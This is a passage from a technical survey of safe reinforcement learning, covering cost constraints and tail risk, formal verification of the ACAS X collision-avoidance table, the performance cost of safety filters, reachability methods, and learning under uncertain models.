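Later researchers kept the trust region but changed how they constrain cost. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 successor that builds the constraint into its measure of distance between policies and so updates the policy cautiously near the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to limit the probability that cost exceeds a given threshold, instead of limiting the average cost.

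### Within budget on average

That change of target responds to the main objection to constrained MDPs. Oh and colleagues argue that a limit on expected cost still permits rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs, which conflicts with the idea that engineers should be able to name conditions under which a system never fails in a specified way. They require a failure probability of zero, which is the limiting case where the budget is zero.

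Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far a policy's worst episodes can exceed a cost budget that the policy meets on average. They give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but the cost in each of its ten worst episodes is four times the budget. They also tested standard algorithms on simulated tasks with the same budget. The table shows their results for a robot navigating among hazards. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and FOCOPS is another method that constrains expected cost.

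| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average within the budget, which is the limit all the algorithms were meant to meet. CPO earned very little reward, and its worst episodes still exceeded five times the budget. Each row comes from only three or four training runs, but none of the policies came close to keeping its worst episodes within the budget.

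Stricter constraints did not help on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes, and the reward fell towards zero while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Results were better for simulated robots running with a speed limit. On the two running tasks where the worst episodes had the highest costs, several methods brought those costs within budget and still earned a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little or were too rare.

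For the delivery robot, a limit on the expected cost of the worst tenth of runs is ten times as strict as the same limit on the average over all runs. All of route A's failures fall in that tenth, where the expected cost is 0.01, so a budget of 0.001 would now exclude A. But a budget of 0.01 would allow A, and the robot would again fail about 1,000 times in a million runs.

Estimating risk further into the tail takes far more data. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to much worse ones. This would not help on route A, where a run either fails or goes perfectly, so there are no moderately bad outcomes to extrapolate from.

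A penalty has the further problem that someone can misjudge it. Suppose a failure really does harm worth 100,000 and the designer sets the penalty at 1,500. The robot takes route A, and over a million runs it earns an extra 2 million while causing harm worth 100 million. Even a correct penalty fails if the learner gets the probability wrong. With a penalty of 3,000, route A is worth 7, but a learner that believes it fails only once in 2,000 runs will value it at 8.5 and take it. Krasowski and colleagues add that learning the penalty from human feedback is also error-prone, because people find it hard to convey constraints that seldom apply. (A written specification for a proof can contain mistakes too.)

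### When no action is certain to be safe

Another problem with an absolute ban is that it cannot rank risky actions by how dangerous they are. Suppose route B also fails, but only once in a million runs. Neither route is now in the safe action set. If staying still would also endanger the robot, the set is empty, and the ban gives no reason to prefer B to a route a thousand times as dangerous. A penalty still favours B if it is more than about 2,002 per failure.

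Supporters of verified sets can answer that a system never gets into such a state if it starts inside Ω*. But designers can't always choose where a system starts. For example, a collision-avoidance system on an aircraft matters most when another aircraft is already close.

### Proofs against an optimised table

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed such a system, ACAS X, to succeed the one that large passenger aircraft carry. It advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid one of the two. It relies on a table of scores, which the designers computed from an MDP with estimated probabilities for how aircraft move. The MDP gives a large negative value to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It gives a small negative value to an alert, because pilots will not accept a system that interrupts them too often.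 If a near collision counted 10,000 times as much as an alert, the optimisation would favour not alerting whenever an alert lowered the chance of a near collision by less than 1 in 10,000.

The designers computed the table from a model, so it does not test how well a learner estimates risks by trial and error. But Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared its advice with independent proofs, which shows what happens when safety is weighed against other goals. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it prevents a near collision. For an instruction to climb, they traced the lowest path that a compliant pilot could fly. An intruder that stays far enough below or to the side of this path is also far enough from any other path a compliant pilot could fly. They proved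 these regions correct with a theorem prover, so they could check each point of the table with simple arithmetic.

They checked 648,591,384,375 points. If the pilot is assumed to react after three seconds, then at 97.7 per cent of the points either the table's advice was safe or no alternative advisory was provably safe. The published figure does not separate these two cases. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15.2 billion points, the table's advice failed the safety condition although another available advisory met it.

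In one of these cases, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. If both kept going, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is not to climb, and if the pilot levels off, a near collision follows about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then set out to improve. The developers had independently found this kind of behaviour in simulations.

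Many of the other counterexamples arose only because the first analysis assumed that the pilot follows an advisory for ever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore allowed a later advisory to correct the first. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the assumed pilot response. In the remaining counterexamples, following the table's advice could leave no provably safe correction, although a provably safe sequence of advisories existed. This supports the objection that an optimised system can pass over a safe option.

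Another 11 to 14 billion states had no sequence of advisories that met the conditions. Some may be safe, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. In others there is too little time to avoid a collision. A pilot in level flight who immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity gains only about 36 feet in three seconds, which is not enough to avoid an aircraft at the same height three seconds away. In such states a verified set is empty, but the table still ranks the advisories.

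The counts do not measure how dangerous ACAS X is, because they treat every state equally, however often it occurs in flight. The comparison also assumes straight flight paths and exact knowledge of both aircraft, and it covers only the points stored in the table, not the values the system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification.

They turned counterexamples into stress tests for the developers and discussed three ways of adding the proved regions to ACAS X. The designers could give unproved advisories a prohibitive score during the optimisation, check each final advisory and replace it if necessary, or adjust the scores in flight. With the first option, the designers would still have to decide how large the score should be, as with the delivery robot's penalty. The second requires an extra component, but it guarantees a safe advisory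 wherever the model holds and such an advisory exists.

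## Does keeping to the verified set cost performance?

A policy limited to some of the actions never beats the best policy that can choose from all of them. For the delivery robot, a ban on failures rules out route A and leaves route B, which earns 8 instead of 10. Researchers agree on this, but they disagree about whether a safety filter reduces performance more than the safety requirement itself does, either because it disturbs the learning or because it blocks harmless actions.

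Oh and colleagues argue that keeping to the verified set does not inherently reduce performance, and they prove that with an ideal filter the loss disappears in the long run. They write that people commonly expect a loss, and cite four earlier papers for this view. At least two of those papers make narrower claims, which the proof does not contradict.

### What the earlier papers claimed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studies how projection affects learning. Suppose the follower in the cruise control example is 1 unit behind the leader at equal speed, where closing the gap is unsafe. Its Q-table correctly values holding the gap at 2 and opening it at 3, but values closing it at 10, an estimate that no experience has corrected. The learner proposes closing and projection changes this to holding, so the follower gets 2 when it could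 have had 3 by opening.

For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues propose picking the safe action with the highest value, which here is opening. Policy-gradient methods need a correction to the gradient. For a random policy, the learner should use the log-probability of the action it proposed and the advantage of the action the filter executed. The performance loss they describe arises when the learning doesn't account for the projection. They write that the size of this loss depends on the problem and is "not investigated here".

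A theorem in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the reward that a finished policy can lose when an engineer adds a filter to it. The loss is at most

√2 × γε√δ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest advantage of any action, positive or negative, and δ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's probabilities in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, no filter could cost more than 100 anyway, because each step loses at most 1 and the discounted steps add up to 100. The bound drops below 100 only when δ is under about 0.00005. For a mask, that means hiding fewer than about 1 in 20,000 of the policy's proposals in every state. If projection piles part of a continuous distribution onto the edge of the safe set, δ is infinite. So the bound offers little reassurance about a filter that intervenes often.

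In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) write that filters engineers fix before training can "unnecessarily limit exploration and impede learner performance". Their system, Revel, starts with a simple controller and an invariant that proves it safe. A neural network may act whenever every possible next state lies inside the invariant, and otherwise the simple controller acts. After a round of learning, Revel fits a new simple controller to the improved behaviour and proves that one safe too, so the permitted actions change as the learner improves. In tests on ten control problems, Revel found policies that outperformed those learned with a fixed filter.

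Anderson and colleagues also bound the average gap between Revel's simple controllers and the best one. One term in the bound is proportional to how often the shield acts, and more training shrinks it only if the shield acts less often. They attribute this to the network learning nothing useful from steps where the shield chose the action. However, a learner that records its own proposals can still learn from those steps.

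### The theorem

Oh and colleagues count the filter as part of the environment. They call a filter φ perfect if it meets two conditions in every state s of Ω*, the largest set in which the system can stay safe for ever:

1. φ(s, u) is in U_safe(s) for every proposal u;
2. φ(s, u) = u whenever u is already in U_safe(s).

The first condition means that no unsafe action gets through, and the second that the filter leaves every safe action alone. The theorem then makes three claims about learning with such a filter:

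- The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy's expected reward in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best safe policy in the real environment.

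The first claim follows by induction, as it did for justified speculative control. The second holds, as it did for Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, because the filter and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process.

To prove the third, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best values in the two environments. Let V be any function that gives each state a value. In the filtered environment, the best a learner can do from state s is

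max over all u of { R(s, φ(s, u)) + γ × expected V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action φ(s, u). In the real environment, a policy limited to safe actions can get

max over u in U_safe(s) of { R(s, u) + γ × expected V(s′) }.

The first condition guarantees that φ(s, u) is always a safe action, and the second guarantees that every safe action is φ(s, u) for some proposal u. The two maxima are therefore equal. The best values are those for which V(s) equals this maximum in every state, and since γ is below 1, only one bounded V satisfies that. (The reach-avoid equation could have many solutions because it has no discount.) So the best attainable values are the same in both environments. A policy in the filtered environment also earns exactly what its executed version earns in the real one, because both produce the same actions and states with the same probabilities.

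The follower with values of 2 for holding and 3 for opening does better when it trains with the projection in place. It learns that proposing to close also leads to holding and is worth only 2, so it proposes opening instead and gets 3. This avoids the one-third loss of reward that occurred when the filter was added after training.

### What the theorem requires

The result depends on several conditions:

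- A perfect filter exists.
- Every training run starts in Ω*.
- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.
- The learning algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy, and whatever it needs for that, such as trying every action often enough, still holds with the filter on.
- The same filter stays on after training.

Revel's changing shield breaks the third condition, and so would a car whose brakes wear out. Oh and colleagues name Q-learning with a table and some actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, as meeting the fourth. Learners with large neural networks generally have no guarantee of meeting it. The fifth condition rules out training with a filter and then removing it.

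The theorem guarantees only the performance of the best safe policy, which for the delivery robot on routes A and B is 8, not 10. The guarantee holds only in the limit of training, with no bound on how long training takes to approach it, so the poor driving of Fulton and Platzer's restricted learner is consistent with the theorem. In theory, it does not matter which safe action replaces an unsafe one, because the best safe policy never needs a replacement. But the choice mattered a good deal in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, where training was finite.

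### A learner can stall before the limit

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain one way a learner can fail to reach an optimum that the filter allows. Suppose the follower's safe accelerations run from −1 to 4, the best is 0, and its policy currently proposes −1.5. Projection changes this to −1. It does the same to −1.4 and −1.6, so a small change in the proposal does not affect the reward. The slope the learner follows is therefore zero, and the policy does not change. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

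Random variation in the proposals can move the learner out of the flat region if some of them fall inside the safe set. Errors in the learned values can also help by accident, because they give the region a slope. The common remedy is a penalty on the size of the correction, which restores the slope. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this changes the learner's objective, but with a perfect filter it doesn't change the highest reward the executed actions can earn, because the best safe policy proposes only safe actions and never incurs the penalty. A network that can't represent that policy may still give up some reward to reduce corrections.

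Markgraf and colleagues also compare putting the projection in the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem, with putting it in the policy, where the learner calculates gradients through it. They prove that the best attainable values are equal. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was in the policy, but with a suitable penalty, putting it there worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment on a range of tasks.

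### The same argument in 2020

Much of the argument for Oh and colleagues' optimality result appeared five years earlier, though they present the result as the first of its kind. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues wrap the environment in a safety check that uses random replacement. They prove that every safe policy has the same expected reward in the wrapped environment as in the original, and that every policy in the wrapped environment corresponds to a safe policy in the original with the same expected reward. The best policy in the wrapped environment therefore corresponds to the best safe policy in the original.

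In their proof, an action is safe if the checker accepts it. If the checker rejects half of the harmless actions, the proof still holds, but "the best safe policy" then means the best policy that uses only actions the checker accepts. Oh and colleagues' main addition is to specify the set for which the phrase has its ordinary meaning. Hunt and colleagues also assume only that the algorithm converges in the original environment, which does not guarantee that it converges in the wrapped one. Oh and colleagues therefore assume convergence on a class of environments that includes both.

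Hunt and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks in which the learner saw only images. An object detector supplied the positions the safety check needed. The table gives median results from at least four runs per task, with PPO as the unfiltered learner.

| Task | Final reward, unfiltered | Final reward, filtered | Unsafe actions in training, unfiltered | Unsafe actions in training, filtered |
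|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The filter reduced reward by at most a small amount on any task. In the cruise control task, the filtered learner earned nearly twice as much reward as the unfiltered one. This suggests that Fulton and Platzer's learner drove poorly more because of its training than because of the restriction, although the two experiments used different models and learning algorithms. The last two rows are weaker evidence of the filter's effect on reward, because neither learner did well on those tasks.

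### Two tasks with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The learner drives a small car with two powered wheels in a square area enclosed by a wall. In the Goal task, it has to reach a fixed point without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for travelling faster round a circle and staying closer to the line, but it must not cross the wall.

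They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Two of the methods combine SAC with a filter. Both filters use a learned fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, but they decide differently when to use it:

- The value-based filter consults a neural network that estimates whether the car can stay safe. The network can be wrong, so this filter has no guarantee.
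- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps under the fallback. It permits the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. A stopped car can stay where it is, so stopping is a known safe state, and the filter has a guarantee as long as the simulation is accurate.

The other two methods are CPO and SAC with no filter, where a violation ends the run. Oh and colleagues plot most of their results without giving numbers, so the table describes those results in words.

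| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none on either task | about equal to unfiltered SAC | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | about equal to unfiltered SAC | about equal to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most on Goal, most on Circle | matched by both filtered learners | below the rollout-based filter |
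| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower, though equal after longer training | very low, though equal to unfiltered SAC after longer training |

The zero in the first row covers only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the learner took on Goal. The fallback presumably crashed often while learning what to avoid. Crashes are acceptable in a simulator, and an engineer can also reuse the fallback for other tasks with the same car and hazards.

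The returns support the practical advice to train with the filter on, but they do not test the theorem closely, because neither filter is perfect. The value-based filter makes mistakes, and Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for it and kept the one with the best results. The rollout-based filter blocks an action whenever its own fallback cannot stop the car in time, even if a better driver could.

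The result on Circle also weakens the evidence that the filtered learners reached the best safe return. Unfiltered SAC could have followed any safe policy and earned the same return, so its best possible return is at least as high as any filtered learner's. Yet it levelled off below the learner with the rollout-based filter, so it must have stopped improving before it reached its optimum. The filtered learners may have done the same. Matching the baselines therefore shows only that the filters did no visible harm on these two tasks.

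### A safe route that nobody has proved

The perfect filter is the condition that fails most often in practice, because verification methods usually prove only some of the safe actions to be safe. Suppose the delivery robot also has a route C, through an aisle between storage racks, which earns 20. The robot has 0.2 metres to spare on each side and never strays more than 0.1 metres from its path, so route C is safe. But the engineers can prove only that it never strays more than 0.3 metres. The filter therefore blocks route C, leaving only route B.

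| Filter | Routes it permits | Best return per run | Total over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | B and C | 20 | 20,000 |
| Based on the 0.3-metre bound | B | 8 | 8,000 |

The proof of the theorem still works if the verified set replaces the safe action set, provided that verified actions always keep the system in states that have another verified action. The theorem then guarantees the best return within the verified set, which is 8. More training can't recover the other 12. The learner never enters the aisle, so its records don't show that a higher return is possible, and its learning curve levels off just as it would under a perfect filter.

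The loss in performance depends on whether the filter blocks the actions that the task rewards most, not on the share of safe actions it blocks. If the building had 98 other safe routes worth 5 each, a filter that blocked all 98 and permitted B and C would not reduce performance, while one that blocked only C would reduce it by 12 per run.

### Extensions from 2026

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to two-player games with opposed interests. The original doesn't cover these games, because what is safe or rewarding for one player depends on what the other does. They define an action as safe only if the player can stay safe whatever the opponent does. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the real game between players who keep to safe actions. Neither player can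 then gain by switching to another safe policy. The extended theorem doesn't cover an opponent willing to take unsafe actions.

They tested the idea on four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, the filtered learner had the highest win rate when compared with eight other safe learning methods, and it was the hardest to exploit in the version with equal roles. The learner used a learned filter, which the theorem does not cover.

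Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to a method that learns both the filter and the task policy. They state that the result is not a guarantee for the controller they deploy, because its filter only approximates a perfect one. On a simulated humanoid that has to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, the method reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the return achieved without a filter. When no safe action remains, the filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, for example, the robot falls away from the person next to it.

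*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) studies filters that account for the cost of later corrections as well as the present one. It bounds the total cost of those corrections relative to the best controller that the filter's barrier function permits. This comparison doesn't show whether the barrier function itself excludes something useful, as the 0.3-metre bound did.

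### How to measure the cost of an imperfect filter

The return lost to an incomplete proof is the best return within the safe action set minus the best return within the verified set. For route C, this was 20 − 8 = 12. An engineer can calculate both numbers for a small system such as the cruise control, which has two continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact numerical methods at about six. The engineer would compute Ω* and then use dynamic programming to find the best return twice, once with all the safe actions and once with only the verified ones. Training a learner within the verified set would then show how far its return falls below the second number. That shortfall is the return lost to unfinished learning, measured separately from the return lost to missing proofs. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Hunt and colleagues report this comparison.

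On a large system, nobody can compute the best safe return, but it can't exceed the best return of any policy. If a learner inside a verified set comes close to that upper limit, the missing proofs have reduced its return only slightly. Zhang and colleagues' 97 per cent is a similar comparison, but their filter was learned rather than verified, and an unfiltered learner may itself fall short of the limit, as SAC did on Circle. A large shortfall would be harder to interpret because the safety requirement, the missing proofs and the training could each contribute to it. To separate these causes, the engineers would have to prove more actions safe, train again and see whether the return rises.

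## How much can be verified, and what happens when the model is wrong?

A verification method must cover infinitely many behaviours with a finite computation, so it usually includes some behaviours that cannot occur. If one of these ends in a crash, the method rejects the action that leads to it, even if the action is safe. Proving more actions safe therefore takes a method that suits the system, and some systems don't have one yet.

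### Why safe actions get rejected

In the cruise control example, the follower brakes at rate A = 4, so at an approach speed of 12 it needs a gap of 18 to recover. Suppose the brakes weaken when hot, and the engineers know only that A lies between 3 and 4. They have to assume 3 in their proof, which raises the required gap to 24. On a day when the brakes deliver 4, gaps between 18 and 24 are safe at that speed, but the proof excludes them.

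Robot planners rule out safe options in the same way. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes FaSTrack, which plans quickly with a simplified model and inflates every obstacle by the largest tracking error that could result. A bound like this ruled out route C for the delivery robot.

A method can also exclude safe states because it can represent only certain boundary shapes. The true boundary for approaching cars is the curve r = v²/8, where r is the gap and v is the approach speed. A method restricted to straight boundaries could prove the rule "keep the gap at least twice the approach speed" for speeds up to 8. The rule works because opening the gap lowers the required gap by 8 per time unit, while the real gap shrinks by at most 8. But at an approach speed of 2, the rule requires a gap of 4, when 0.5 would be safe.

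Methods that follow a whole set of states forward in time can lose precision at every step. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees per step, and the method can store only upright squares. The smallest upright square around the turned one has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the stored square is 16 times as wide as the true one. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect.

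### What each method can handle

The table compares the main methods. Its entries on reachability and barrier functions largely follow Wang and colleagues.

| Method | What limits it | How its set differs from the largest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid | about six state variables | very little, if the grid is fine |
| Set-based reachability | a fixed controller and growing imprecision; cost can grow polynomially with the number of variables | too small |
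| Barrier functions from a formula | equations with a suitable structure | often too small; can include unsafe states if control is limited |
| Theorem proving | finding an invariant, often with expert help | too small if the invariant is too strict |
| Neural approximation | training data and computing time | can be too small or too large |

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid method from the first section, computes how close the system comes to failure under the best control. Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points for a small vehicle on a race track, with five state variables. A sixth variable with 50 values would raise that to about 8 billion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* puts the usual limit at five or six variables and adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes, which is too slow for a robot that must react to new obstacles.

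Barrier functions avoid the grid, but a common recipe for them can accept unsafe states. For the cruise control, the recipe starts from the gap r and also requires v + γr ≥ 0, because the follower can change r only through v. With γ = 2, this accepts a gap of 10 at an approach speed of 20. Staying inside the set would then require braking of 40, ten times the follower's limit. The follower needs a gap of 50 to stop closing in, so it will crash. At a gap of 1, the same recipe is too restrictive, allowing approach speeds only up to 2 when 2.8 would be safe. On the race track, Wang and colleagues found that the recipe's set contained many states outside the largest safe set. The theorem behind the recipe assumes unlimited control, which no vehicle has.

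A backup barrier function respects the limits. Like the rollout-based filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments, it simulates a fixed emergency manoeuvre and checks that the manoeuvre ends in a known safe state, so the quality of the result is limited by the quality of the manoeuvre. For example, if the follower's backup opens the gap at 2 instead of 4, the filter requires twice the distance.

A single proof can cover a whole family of systems. The cruise control proof, for example, covers every gap, every speed and all positive values of A, B and T. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a framework in which a computer can in principle settle every required proof if the model has no unknown functions and its differential equations have polynomial solutions. This may take very long, because the worst-case time for such formulas grows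 doubly exponentially with the number of variables. In other cases, an expert may have to guide the prover. They also consider designing such a shield for a realistic system inherently complex, because the design typically depends on insight into the domain.

### Networks that scale further

A neural network trained to roughly satisfy the safety equation at sampled states can replace the grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. They also applied their method to a small racing car whose inputs consisted of more than 16,000 numbers.

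A network that is accurate on a benchmark may still be wrong at states that nobody sampled, so benchmark accuracy is not a proof. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which uses random sampling instead of a grid, reports a pursuit game with 15 vehicles and 45 state variables. A grid with 101 points per variable would need about 10⁹⁰ cells, while the new method needed 7.2 megabytes per iteration. The paper describes this result as showing "scalability, not certified accuracy".

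Adding samples reduces the error more slowly as the number of variables grows. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) found this in simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. Aiming the samples at revealing cases helped at every size but did not remove the effect. If the number of samples needed grows as r⁻ⁿ, where r is the permitted error and n the number of variables, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples for four variables and 256 times as many for eight.

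Some methods would be wrong even with a perfectly trained network. Reinforcement learning can learn the safety value by trial and error, but to make the calculation converge, its designers replace the safety equation with

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min { l(s), max over u of V(s′) }.

Suppose a robot is 10 units from an obstacle and moving so fast that, whatever it does, it will be 1 unit inside the obstacle after the next step and stay there. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, so the robot counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, it gives −0.89, and the robot correctly counts as unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that the solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

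An engineer could restore the guarantee by verifying the finished network, but would then face the same difficulty with continuous inputs that the Johns Hopkins team had.

### When the model monitor fails

Even a correct proof covers only systems that behave like its model. When the model monitor in justified speculative control returns false, the safety theorem no longer applies, and lines 7 and 8 of the algorithm let the learner choose from all actions, including those outside the verified safe set.

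Fulton and Platzer justify this by pointing out that the model no longer describes the system, so its list of safe actions may be wrong too. Suppose a fault has swapped two signals, so that the command to open the gap closes it. A filter that allowed only that command would drive the follower into the leader, while a learner that could try other actions might avoid the collision.

A fixed fallback is better when the error is brief. Suppose the gap is 10, the cars are approaching at 2 and the follower closes the gap. The model predicts a gap of 7 and an approach speed of 4, but a disturbance leaves a gap of only 5. The monitor returns false, so all three actions become available. Opening brings the cars to equal speed at a gap of 3. Closing leads to a gap of 0 at an approach speed of 6, so the cars collide. The verified controller would have allowed only opening, because the model's account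 of braking was still accurate despite the error in the last step. The learner may also have no experience of closing the gap in such states, because the filter has always prevented it.

False alarms strengthen the case for a fallback. Fulton and Platzer mention that a monitor can be stricter than the model and reject steps the model allows. Their example monitor, for a car on a straight road, checks whether the measured position and speed exactly equal the calculated ones. On a real car, tiny sensor errors would make that check fail at almost every step, so the learner would hardly ever be restricted. Engineers can prevent this by including a range of errors in the model, but a wider range makes the verified set smaller.

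No fallback has a guarantee once the model is wrong, so the better one depends on which errors are likely. A single failed check could come from a passing disturbance or a broken actuator, but many failures in a row suggest that something has broken.

### Small pushes and persistent errors

Fulton and Platzer tested their rule by repeating their cruise control experiment with a disturbance that had a 5 per cent chance of reducing the gap by an extra 2 units.

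| Training steps | Restricted: crashed | Restricted: steady | Ordinary: crashed | Ordinary: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 306 | 10,950 | 153 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 339 | 10,546 | 87 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 484 | 10,561 | 45 |

(Their text mentions 20,000 possible starting states, but each row of their table adds up to 12,848.)

They attribute all of the restricted learner's crashes to the injected faults. A single push can cause a crash. For example, at a gap of 5 and an approach speed of 2, the follower is allowed to close the gap because the model predicts a remaining gap of 2, exactly what the follower needs to recover. A push reduces the remaining gap to 0, and then neither free choice nor a fallback can prevent the crash.

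The low crash numbers are less impressive than they look, because a push of 2 units does no harm when the leader is far ahead. After 100,000 training steps, the restricted learner fell behind the leader when it started from 12,359 of the starting states. A driver that kept a gap of between 5 and 10 would have faced a harder test.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a version in which the learner, after a failed check, is rewarded for returning to states that the model describes. They counted the starting states that led to a crash:

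| Perturbation | Original rule | With the reward for returning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

It isn't clear whether the percentages are the probability of a push or its size. Fulton and Platzer write that the modified version begins to do better as the perturbation grows, but the largest difference is 7 states out of about 12,848. If the crashes were independent random events, a difference of about 9 between counts of this size would be ordinary, and the paper reports no repeated runs. If pushes are equally likely everywhere, the learner also can't avoid them, so it can learn little from the extra reward.

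Persistent errors were far more dangerous. In their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer multiplied the follower's acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed constant throughout each training episode. In 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, justified speculative control crashed 204 times, while a new method had no crashes.

### Acting safely under several models

That method, model update learning, starts with several models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model. After each step, the algorithm deletes the models the observation contradicts. As models are deleted, more actions become available.

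Suppose the road is either dry, with A = 4, or wet, with A = 2, and B is 2 in both cases. The gap is 6 and the cars are approaching at a speed of 2. Closing for one period would leave a gap of 3 and an approach speed of 4.

| Model | Distance needed to recover after closing | Is closing safe? | Predicted result of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, A = 4 | 2 | yes | gap 6, separating at 2 |
| Wet, A = 2 | 4 | no | gap 5, equal speed |

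The learner must open the gap, because only the dry model permits closing. If the sensors then show a gap of 6 with the cars separating at 2, the algorithm deletes the wet model. The next time the follower is at a gap of 6 and approaching at 2, it may close the gap. If the sensors show a gap of 5 at equal speed instead, the algorithm deletes the dry model and the wet model's stricter rule remains.

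Closing the gap would not have distinguished the models, because both predict the same result. Fulton and Platzer add a version that sometimes requires an action that will distinguish them, if that action is safe under all the models. They prove that if such an action exists in every state for every wrong model, the probability that a wrong model remains under consideration tends to zero. These experiments can reduce reward, since a follower that opens the gap to test its brakes falls behind.

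The safety theorem requires one model on the original list to be correct. That model never contradicts an observation, so the algorithm never deletes it, and every action the learner takes is safe under it. The models must also have at least one safe action in common. If one model predicts that a cyclist will swerve left and another predicts that the cyclist will swerve right, there may be no action safe under both.

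The condition matters in practice. Suppose the road is icy and A is really 1. At a gap of 7 and an approach speed of 2, both models permit closing, and both correctly predict a gap of 4 and an approach speed of 4. But the follower now needs a distance of 8 to recover. When its next attempt to open the gap contradicts both models, a crash is already unavoidable. The published algorithm would then have no models left on its list. Every action is trivially "safe under every model on the list" when the list is empty, so the algorithm would allow any action, as in justified speculative control.

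Fulton and Platzer make the list more likely to include a correct model by generating variations of an existing model and adapting its proof to each one. A variation can add a disturbance, replace an unknown quantity with a measured value or make a stationary obstacle move. Another procedure uses recorded data to derive simple equations of motion, along with a controller and a proof.

Deleting a model can also become a mistake later, for instance if a dry road turns wet. In one simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full list of models between the two parts of the trip.

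### Bounds that tighten during operation

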